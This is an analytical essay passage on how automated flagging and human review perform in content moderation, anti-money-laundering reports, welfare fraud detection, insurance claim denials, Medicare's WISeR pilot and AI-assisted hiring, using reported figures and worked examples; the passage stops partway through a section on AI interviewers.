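Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can ask a platform to review a moderation decision. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed since the law took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome in the second half of 2025. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to an error rate that platforms calculate themselves.

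It isn't very close, because it depends on who complains. Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 contain a striking example.

| | Cybersecurity | Hateful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | 1,577,212 | 923,388 |
| Complaints, as a share of removals | 2.6% | 21.4% |
| Items restored, as a share of complaints | 93.6% | 11.6% |
| Items restored, as a share of removals | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Facebook restored the same share of what it had removed, 2.5%, for both cybersecurity and hateful conduct. Judged by complaints alone, it would seem almost always wrong about cybersecurity and usually right about hateful conduct. Spammers may not bother to complain about a deleted link, while people whose posts are removed after an argument often do. The true error rate could be higher than 2.5% in either category, since many people with a good case never complain. It could also be lower, because a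 second review can wrongly restore content. Meta says that not all restored content was removed by mistake, and that not all mistakes lead to restoration.

Meta also reports that it restored 4.1% of everything that automation acted on across Facebook and Instagram in the EU, prompted by users or its own checks. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall rate is lower probably because it also covers the millions of fake accounts that Meta deletes and seldom restores.

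The appeals process can also hide errors. During the pandemic, Meta had too few reviewers to offer everyone an appeal. Users could still register that they disagreed, but the company left these cases out of its appeal counts until 2022, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*. The shortage therefore made appeals look rarer when review was weaker. By Maynard's count, YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users in the second half of 2025 for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. The suspensions may be a sensible response to spam, but they could also discourage people with real grievances.

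Independent appeal bodies decide against platforms more often. According to the Commission, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Maynard puts the figure for all very large platforms at 85.5% in the second half, but the bodies decided only 7,770 cases in that half, brought by unusually persistent people. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) also says that in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms do not supply the content the Centre would need to judge the decision.

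### How much time moderators get

The Guardian reported in 2017 that Facebook moderators often had "just 10 seconds" to decide on a post. Managers also judged them on accuracy. Casey Newton reported in The Verge in 2019 that second reviewers at a contractor's office in Phoenix re-checked a sample of each moderator's decisions, with a target of 95% accuracy. This target gives moderators a reason to slow down, although it actually measures how often another hurried employee agrees with them.

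Since then, platforms have moved much of the work to software. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). It removed about 104 million items in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review. People reviewed the other 6 million or so, which is roughly 13 removals per moderator per working day. Moderators also check posts that stay up, and removal counts leave that work out, so they don't show how long moderators spend on each case.

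TikTok says 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct in the second half of 2025. If so, the software exceeded the accuracy target for human moderators in Phoenix but still wrongly removed about 2.5 million items. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same period. Both figures could be correct because complaints can concern other kinds of decision, such as account bans or refusals to remove a reported post.

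Handling complaints quickly does not show that they are handled carefully either. Meta's median time to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram is 0.9 hours, including waiting, so the time anyone spends on a case must usually be shorter.

### What happened when Meta removed less

In January 2025, Meta announced that it was making too many mistakes in moderating content. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, not counting large spam attacks, and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been wrong. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company began relying more on user reports to find milder violations, while its software kept searching for illegal and severe ones. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised thresholds on others, and sometimes required several layers of review before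 a removal.

Content actioned and the proactive rate both fell in many policy areas, so Meta looked worse by two of its usual measures. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta acted on 3.4 million items of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. But mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later reported a reduction of more than 75%.

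The digital-rights group SMEX objected that a platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals. This is a good objection to using the number of mistakes, which would have halved if Meta had removed half as much with the same precision. It has less force against precision, the share of removals that were correct, for which Meta began publishing global figures in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell from nearly 13% to about 8%.

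A small error rate can still mean many mistakes. Meta emphasised that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* puts this at more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in a single quarter. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) adds that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. High precision on spam could therefore keep overall precision high even if precision on political speech is much lower.

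Meta probably misses more violations now. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed part of that rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was 0.20–0.21%, about three times the level at the end of 2024. Looser enforcement doesn't explain all of this increase, since Meta attributed a rise in late 2025 largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples, and the latest rise to world events.

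Most of this pattern comes from a stricter threshold, but the software seems to have improved too. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while overall precision held steady. Meta credits the fall in prevalence to large language models.

The case that platforms rewarded volume is fairly weak. Platforms publicise removals and proactive rates, but Meta has called prevalence its most important measure since at least 2021. Human review has clearly shrunk at TikTok, and most removals at Facebook happen without it, but there is no good evidence that decisions became worse as a result. Meta's admission shows that a platform could remove millions of items a day, with high proactive rates, while up to a fifth of its removals were wrong.

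### When one platform's removals become a police queue

A platform's work on a piece of content normally ends with its removal, but American law also requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports to police around the world.

In 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that these reports were overwhelming investigators. Many lacked the details needed to identify an offender, and police struggled to tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. Automation sometimes added to their work. If a platform did not state that an employee had viewed a file, American investigators might need a warrant to open it, so a platform that skipped a few seconds of review could take up hours of a detective's time.

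That year, Meta changed how it sent tips, which lowered its count and probably made its reports more useful. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that when many people shared the same viral image, the company had been sending a separate tip for each copy. At NCMEC's request, it began to group these tips, so that 100 shares in a day produced one tip instead of 100. Investigators kept access to the same information.

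The number of tips Meta sends has since grown again, from over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth. Tips about inappropriate contact with children rose from 281,000 to 660,000. That could reflect more abuse, better detection or a looser threshold, and Meta's totals don't show how many tips helped police. In a letter to the US senator Chuck Grassley, Meta acknowledged that police in many countries can receive reports faster than they can assess them. If each tip took ten minutes to read, 2.6 million tips would occupy about 830 full-time staff for the quarter.

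A low threshold is easier to defend for suspected child abuse than for spam, because missing a real case may leave a child with an abuser. But an extra tip helps only if somebody reads it in time, and weak tips can make urgent ones wait longer to be read.

### Designing the software and the queue together

Lee, Namkoong and Zeng try to avoid this problem in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) by choosing the software for its effect on the whole queue. In their model of content moderation, users or automated filters flag posts, and an AI model drops the safest-looking ones from review. Meta has similarly started using language models to take posts out of review queues when they are very probably harmless. In the paper's system, a second AI model sorts the remaining posts into categories, each with its own queue, and a human reviewer must choose which queue to take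 the next post from.

If the model always categorized posts correctly, a good rule would be to divide the harm caused by an hour's delay by the time needed for review, and review the posts with the highest result first. But the model sometimes puts posts in the wrong queue. Lee and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many posts of each true category a queue contains and averaging the harm caused by delaying them.

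Suppose an hour's delay does 4 units of harm if a post is a threat and 1 unit if it isn't, and that a threat takes 8 minutes to review and any other post takes 1 minute. Actual threats make up 60% of the posts in the queue labelled "threat" and 20% of those in the queue labelled "other".

| | "Threat" queue | "Other" queue |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 5.2 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Priority if the labels were right | 4/5.2 = 0.77 | 1/2.4 = 0.42 |
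| Average cost of delay | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Corrected priority | 2.8/5.2 = 0.54 | 1.6/2.4 = 0.67 |

Someone who trusted the labels would start with the "threat" queue, but the corrected rule starts with the other queue. In the full model, the harm from delay also grows faster the longer a post waits, so the priorities keep changing. Lee and colleagues prove that their rule is close to the best possible when reviewers are almost fully busy. In a simulation built from real online comments, it also beat the best of 672 versions of a more complicated machine-learning method.

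The same calculation can guide the choice of software. Two models with equal precision and recall may cause different delays because they confuse different categories, so Lee and colleagues compare models by the total cost of waiting. They also set the number of reviewers and the strictness of the first filter together, because a looser filter makes the queue longer.

Their model assumes that human review reveals the truth about a post and that review time depends on the kind of post. It doesn't account for reviewers rushing when the queue is long and missing more as a result, so the best schedule in the model could be a poor one for real reviewers.

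## Do more fraud flags catch more fraud?

Much as online platforms must send tips to the police, American banks must report possible signs of crime. They file *suspicious activity reports* with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Software monitors customers' transactions and raises alerts, and bank staff decide which alerts to report. FinCEN gives investigators access to the reports, any of which could lead to an investigation.

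### The economics of crying wolf

A bank will report too many transactions if missing a crime can cost it millions while a needless report takes an employee an hour. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this formally. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction, but it cannot tell the government how strong its suspicion is. The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions. It fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, but never for reporting a harmless one.

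Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time.

| | Looks suspicious | Looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 10,800 | 89,200 |
| Laundering | 900 | 100 |
| Share that is laundering | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Chance that the government finds the truth | 74% | 1% |

The last row assumes that the bank reports only what looks suspicious. In the model, the government's best effort is proportional to the share of laundering in each group, so it looks 74 times as hard at the reported transactions. (The 1% is an invented starting point.)

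Let *q* be the chance that an ordinary-looking transaction is laundering, *i* the chance that the government finds the truth about an unreported transaction, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. The bank gains by reporting an ordinary-looking transaction if

*q* × *i* × *F* > *c*.

If filing a report costs $100, the bank reports all 100,000 transactions once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million. The government then cannot tell where to look, so it spreads its effort evenly and catches 89 of the 1,000 cases of laundering, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing. A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $5 per transaction, a bank facing a fine below about $176,000 would rather risk the fine than monitor anything. Between these two amounts, the bank reports only what looks suspicious, and the government catches 670 cases.

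Surprisingly, the model implies that the fine should fall when laundering does more harm, because the government will investigate more and each missed report already carries a greater risk for the bank. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, so that false positives cost them money. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the underlying problem, that one incentive cannot control two kinds of effort.

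In the model, AI software that writes reports faster makes the problem worse. If it cut the cost of filing from $100 to $10, banks would start reporting everything at a fine of about $0.9 million instead of $8.9 million. Software that recognises laundering better makes the problem milder. If it halved the share of laundering among ordinary-looking transactions, the highest safe fine would quadruple, because the government would also investigate those transactions half as often.

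The complete loss of information depends on assuming that a report is only a yes or no. Real reports contain a written account, and investigators can rank them. If banks also attached a reliable score to each report, extra reports would mainly add reading time.

The evidence for crying wolf is mixed. Takáts found that FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and that the yearly growth in banks' reports roughly doubled after 2001. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but much else changed in American law enforcement after the September 2001 attacks. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not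 limited to low-quality ones. Perhaps those banks had been monitoring too little, in which case more pressure would help in Takáts's model too.

### What happens to 4.8 million reports

American institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in the 2022 fiscal year and 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of its reports. The 4% figure probably understates how often reports are used, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank.

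FinCEN's data looks more or less useful depending on which of the agency's own figures one uses. Users ran 63.9 million searches of the data in 2025, and 91% of those who answered a survey found it valuable, though FinCEN admits that the response rate was low. Tax investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened that year started from a bank's filing. FinCEN lists about 20,000 reports that included subjects of FBI investigations in five programmes, or 0.4% of the year's filings.

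These numbers suggest that investigators use the reports mostly as an archive, looking up the names of people they already suspect. Extra reports do little harm in an archive, and an obscure one may prove useful years later. Takáts's argument applies when reports serve as alerts and someone must decide which of 13,000 to read today. The archive is a fair defense of the present volume, but it is expensive and holds the financial details of many people who did nothing wrong.

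Regulators have begun to ease the pressure on banks to file reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that a transaction near the $10,000 threshold for cash reports does not by itself require a suspicious activity report, and that they need not document each decision not to file. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes a broader proposal, issued on 7 April 2026. FinCEN (2026) wants banks' programmes to focus on effectiveness instead of "mere technical compliance". The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. According to an analysis on Mondaq, FinCEN's director would also consider whether a bank supplies highly useful information before taking major enforcement action.

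In Takáts's terms, the proposal lowers the expected penalty for a single missed transaction. But the consultancy K2 Integrity notes that it does not change the reporting requirements, and a bank would still face no penalty for a needless report, only the work of filing it.

Penalizing banks only for the reports they fail to file encourages them to file more, much as paying them per report would. There are no good figures on how long investigators spend on each report, so it is unclear whether they spend less time on each one than before. The evidence that they choose worse cases as a result is weak.

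### Michigan: no reviewer at all

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to automatically accuse people of unemployment fraud and find them guilty. MiDAS compared claimants' reported earnings with their employers' wage reports. Those reports were quarterly, and MiDAS often spread the wages evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 a week for all thirteen weeks, including the eight on benefits.

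MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person had stopped checking. Anyone who did not answer within about ten days, or who gave certain answers, automatically received a finding of fraud. The state demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The state's unemployment agency later reviewed 62,784 of its fraud findings from this period, and published the results in 2017.

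| | Findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

No one reviewed most of these findings, so MiDAS is not a good example of overloaded reviewers. Given more time, the software would still have spread the wages in the same way and produced the same finding when a letter went unanswered. A person with a pay slip could have spotted many of the mistakes in a few minutes.

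The lower error rate in the second row suggests that people caught some of the errors, though it may also be lower because staff handled different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud, so putting a person somewhere in the process was clearly not enough.

IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that the agency's income from fraud penalties rose from about $3 million to $69 million in little more than a year. This suggests the state had a financial reason to like the system's output, though it doesn't show that anyone designed MiDAS to raise money. Human review disappeared for most findings, and the decisions were disastrous.

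### Britain: two in three flags were wrong

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to flag housing benefit claims that may involve fraud or error. Council staff then review the claim and ask the claimant for evidence. The Guardian reported in 2024, from figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that about two-thirds of the claims flagged as high risk over three years were correct. More than 200,000 people had gone through an unnecessary check. In a trial before the launch, 64% of the claims flagged as high risk had involved a wrong payment. In real use only about a third did, little more than half the rate the department expected.

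The needless checks cost about £4.4 million in staff time, or £22 each. If the other 100,000 or so flags led to corrections worth hundreds of pounds each, the department may well have saved more than it spent. The £4.4 million doesn't account for the time claimants spent finding documents or their worry about losing their rent money.

Unlike in Michigan, a false flag here normally led to a review, not directly to a penalty. The reported figures come from what reviewers recorded when they checked the claims. These figures show that the flags had low precision, but not that officials earned credit for the number of flags, that reviewers rushed, or that more people wrongly lost benefits.

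Whether one correct flag in three is a good result depends on how many wrong payments a random check would find. The department has made that comparison for another model, which looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. In 2024, the department reported that this model was about three times as effective at identifying risk as a random control group.

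### Amsterdam: a pilot that could fail

Amsterdam tested its software, Smart Check, against the existing way of working before adopting it. City officials had set out to build a fair system and avoid repeating a national scandal. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm had played a leading role in falsely accusing tens of thousands of Dutch families of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair.

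The system screened applications for social assistance before the city paid anything. It used municipal records such as family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. The City of Amsterdam's algorithm register describes a model, trained on past cases, that used 15 data points to label each application as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the label. The city ran the model on live applications from April to July 2023 and promised to decide afterwards whether it worked better for the people of Amsterdam.

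The developers had found that an early version was biased against applicants with a migration background, and had reweighted the training data to remove the bias. In live use, the model was biased in the other direction and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a problem. Instead, it got more investigations, and they were about as likely to find a problem as those from the ordinary manual process. Amsterdam dropped the project in November 2023.

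The pilot would have been a success if the city had judged it by the number of flags. The city stopped it because officials had defined improvement beforehand and could compare the pilot with the ordinary process. They did not reward a high number of flags, and they kept an employee in charge of each label. But investigators learned the truth mainly about flagged applications (the problem of selective labels), so nobody knows how much fraud the model missed.

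### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

Health insurers also use software to pick out claims, and they usually refuse to pay the ones it selects. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, a system at the American insurer Cigna. It checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on Cigna's list of those that justified the test or procedure. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off on denials in batches. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

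That comes to about 100 hours of work. At one minute per claim, it would have taken 5,000 hours. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so these were automated denials with a doctor's signature, closer to the decisions of Michigan's system than to those of a rushed reviewer.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for routine tests. It also said most claims that went through the tool were paid automatically. The reviews took place after treatment, so by Cigna's account no patient went without care because of them. This is partly right, but a patient could still receive an unexpected bill.

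If the list of diagnoses is sound and the treating doctor entered the right code, reading the file would seldom change the answer. But the public cannot tell how often both conditions were met. According to one of the documents, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so successful appeals are a poor guide to accuracy here, as they are in content moderation.

A year later, Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, told ProPublica that the company tracked doctors' output on a productivity dashboard and that denying cases was the quickest way to reach the target. Her account covered other kinds of review as well as the batch denials. Cigna responded that it expects thorough, independent reviews and does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. There is therefore some evidence that Cigna rewarded volume and strong evidence that doctors almost stopped reviewing PxDx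 denials individually, but no estimate of how many of those denials were wrong.

### Medicare's contractors and their share of the savings

Medicare, the American public insurer for people over 65 and some disabled people, began a pilot in January 2026 that rewards flags more openly than any other case in this field. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, covers 41 kinds of service in six states, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors there must either ask for approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before payment. Six technology companies, one per state, review the requests and claims with the help of AI and earn a share of the money Medicare does not spend as a result.

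CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the calculation. For each denial that qualifies, the contractor receives

payment = *S* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *Q*.

Here *S* is what Medicare would typically have spent, *d* is the share of such claims that it already denied in 2025 for lack of medical need, and *Q* is a quality multiplier. An approval earns nothing, while a denial earns up to $225 if *S* is $1,000 and *d* is 10%.

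The multiplier depends on a quality score, which reflects accuracy and timeliness, according to CMS.

| Quality score | Multiplier *Q* | Payment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $225.00 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $213.75 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $202.50 |

A contractor that scored zero would still get 90% of the money, and could make up the difference by denying 11% more. This is a weak financial incentive, but CMS can also put pressure on contractors by withholding payments, which it threatened to do to one contractor within two months of the launch.

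The rules on which denials earn payment do more to protect patients. A contractor earns nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval. If a patient or doctor wins an appeal after the contractor has been paid, CMS takes the money back. A human clinician must also review every denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. Doctors who make at least ten requests and get 90% of them approved can earn an exemption, which removes the cases least likely to need review.

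WISeR pays contractors for denials that nobody overturns. This is better than paying for every denial, but some of those denials may still be wrong. An appeal requires a denied claim, and there is normally no claim until the patient has been treated. If a doctor gives up after a refusal and the patient goes without treatment, the contractor keeps the money whether or not the treatment was needed. Kerr's psychiatrists in Florida had a similar incentive, because they earned more for finding people incapacitated, but they didn't risk having to pay the money back.

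In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson summarises letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors during the program's first three months. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for a decision was three days. CMS told the Washington contractor that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Hospitals in Washington said that they used to complete procedures in about two weeks, but approval alone now took four to eight weeks. Contractors blamed technical problems and a rushed launch. The letters don't show how individual patients fared.

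In Texas, contractors' reviewers approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician reviewed the refusals, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. If those percentages cover the same requests, physicians reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals. That counts in favour of human review and heavily against whatever produced the first answer. Private Medicare plans approve 92%, according to a comparison relayed by the AASM, a society of sleep physicians, but I would expect WISeR's rate to be lower because it covers only services that CMS picked on suspicion of waste.

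The best early evidence on how the pilot affects care comes from a *JAMA* study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. Patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of services the pilot did not target did not change significantly, so a general slump in those states is an unlikely explanation. He also notes that the records included patients outside Medicare. The drop among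 patients covered by the rules was therefore probably larger.

Medicare could present this drop as savings, and the contractors are paid roughly as if it were. Neprash said the study couldn't answer the key question of whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped requesting injections that would not have helped, while others may have decided the paperwork was not worth it.

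It is also unclear how much of this involves AI. An unnamed engineer told Think Global Health that the software resembled the text-analysis tools insurers had used for decades, and that CMS employees made the final decisions. If so, WISeR tests a payment scheme more than a new technology.

WISeR rewards denials. But it has also added review, because traditional Medicare rarely checked these services in advance. It is still unclear how carefully clinicians check the denials. In June 2026, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for each state's approval, denial and appeal rates, which would be a first step toward finding out.

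### When Medicare checked the savings

Medicare's Fraud Prevention System began in 2011 to screen claims nationwide and rank suspicious providers for investigators. Congress held it to stricter accounting by requiring the health department's inspector general, an independent auditor, to examine its savings each year. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimated first-year savings of $115 million, but the inspector general found the data too unreliable to certify them.

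CMS then had to separate the savings it had identified from those it could expect to keep. For example, Medicare gains nothing from finding an overpayment if the provider has gone bankrupt.

| | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Savings identified | $211 million | $454 million |
| Savings the inspector general certified | $54 million | $133 million |
| Certified savings per dollar spent | $1.34 | $2.84 |

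The audit removed about three-quarters of the identified savings. The remaining savings more than doubled within a year, as did the return on each dollar spent, so the growth did not come only from higher spending. For most of these leads, investigators still had to build a case before Medicare acted against a provider. The agency improved its results while tying its flags to confirmed savings and keeping people in the process.

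The audit doesn't prove that the accounting caused the improvement, because CMS was adding models and gaining experience at the same time. Savings also don't measure accuracy, since a system can save a lot of money while troubling many honest doctors. In 2017, the inspector general found that CMS could not trace some of the savings to the model that had raised the flag, which made it hard to tell which models to keep.

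## Does faster screening of applicants lead to better hires?

Medicare's auditors could check the savings from fraud flags because investigators eventually found out which providers had overcharged. An employer sees how the people it hired do the job, but almost never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

Hiring software reads applications, scores them and proposes some applicants for interview. Some systems also conduct the interview or reject low scorers automatically. Employers often judge the process by the number of *applicants screened*, the *time to fill* a post (the days from advertising it to someone accepting) and the *cost per hire* (recruiting costs divided by the number of people hired). These measures are supposed to stand in for what the employer wants, which is to hire people who perform well and stay, without rejecting too many who would have been better.

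### Why hiring data hide good applicants

Suppose 500 people apply for 10 posts, and 100 of the applicants would do the job well. The employer uses a filter that instantly rejects anyone with a gap in their work history. It removes 300 people, including 60 of the suitable ones. Recruiters then read the other 200 applications and hire 10 of the 40 suitable applicants who remain.

| | Recruiters read everything | Filter first |
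|---|---|---|
| Applications read by a person | 500 | 200 |
| Reading time at 20 minutes each | 167 hours | 67 hours |
| Share of those read who are suitable | 20% | 20% |
| Suitable people hired | 10 | 10 |

The filter saves 100 hours, and the new staff are as good as before, but it does not help identify suitable applicants. One applicant in five was suitable both before and after filtering, so rejecting three-fifths of the applications at random would have worked just as well. The employer still hires good staff because it has far more suitable applicants than posts. The filter does the most harm to the 60 suitable people with a gap in their work history, who no longer have any chance of being hired. The employer also loses if some of them were outstanding, but its records would not show this.

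Hiring software can make the problem of selective labels permanent. If a firm has rarely hired people with a certain background, software trained on its past hires has little evidence about such applicants and may keep ranking them low.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, treat hiring as a *bandit problem*, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. A firm can select people from groups with a proven record, or it can try people from groups it knows little about and learn how good they are. Ordinary hiring algorithms do only the first. The algorithm that Li and colleagues built adds what MIT Sloan describes as an "exploration bonus" for applicants whose quality the firm knows least about. In simplified form,

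score = predicted chance of success + bonus × uncertainty.

Suppose a firm has hired 12% of the 400 people it interviewed with one kind of background and 10% of the 20 it interviewed with another. The first estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and the second 6.7. Adding a bonus of one standard error to each estimate gives scores of 13.6% and 16.7%, so the firm interviews someone from the less familiar group next. If people from that group keep failing the interview, their estimate falls and the bonus shrinks, so the group automatically loses its priority.

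Li and colleagues tested the method on data from a Fortune 500 firm's recruiting for professional jobs. It improved the quality of the people selected for interview, as measured by the share the firm would eventually hire. This measure is better than counting résumés, but it shows whether the firm's interviewers approved of someone, not whether the person did the job well. They also simulated changes in applicants' quality over time and found that algorithms that explore learned about these changes more effectively. This could be useful now that AI has changed what applications look like.

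### When anyone can write a tailored application

A well-tailored cover letter used to take some effort to write, so it suggested that the applicant was able and interested. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, split at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

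| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Share of jobs for which someone was hired (before = 100) | 100 | 97 |
| Share of jobs completed (before = 100) | 100 | 99 |

An employer who set aside half an hour for each job could give each proposal about a minute before ChatGPT and less than 30 seconds afterwards. AI probably isn't the only reason for the rise in proposals, since the number of freelancers applying also grew. The site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and freelancers used it for 14% of the later proposals, but nobody knows how many others they wrote with ChatGPT.

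Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job description. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value high-scoring proposals, because freelancers had usually spent more time on them, and those who spent more time were more likely to complete the job.

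After ChatGPT was released, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and a high score no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the work. Among proposals written with the site's own tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

To estimate how much this matters for hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and removed the written proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers were hardly worse off, because a 5% fall in wages roughly made up for the weaker hires. Able freelancers lost most, since they tended to charge more and could no longer show why they were worth it.

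The real market changed less, at least by the measures in the table. Employers hired someone for slightly fewer jobs, and freelancers completed almost the same share as before. Completion is a crude measure, though, and AI may have helped weaker coders finish work they would once have abandoned. So there is good evidence that proposals became less informative, but the evidence that employers chose worse people as a result comes only from a simulation.

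Other research mostly agrees about cover letters as a signal. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that freelancers on the same site who got access to the AI tool wrote better-tailored letters and heard back from employers more often. The weakest writers improved most. AI can therefore help each applicant who uses it while making everyone's letters less useful to employers. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters but didn't increase interview invitations, because it mainly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

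According to Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can blur the differences between applicants under some conditions and reveal skill more sharply under others. It would presumably reveal skill where the best workers also get the most out of AI. On Freelancer.com, AI seems to have mostly blurred the differences.

### Slower hiring, more people who stayed

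An interview can supply some of the information that letters have lost, but it takes up a recruiter's time. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with an AI that interviews applicants aloud. A company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

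The table leaves out the applicants who had a choice. Its times are medians for people who applied remotely and then started a job.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Application to interview | 0.51 days | 0.32 days |
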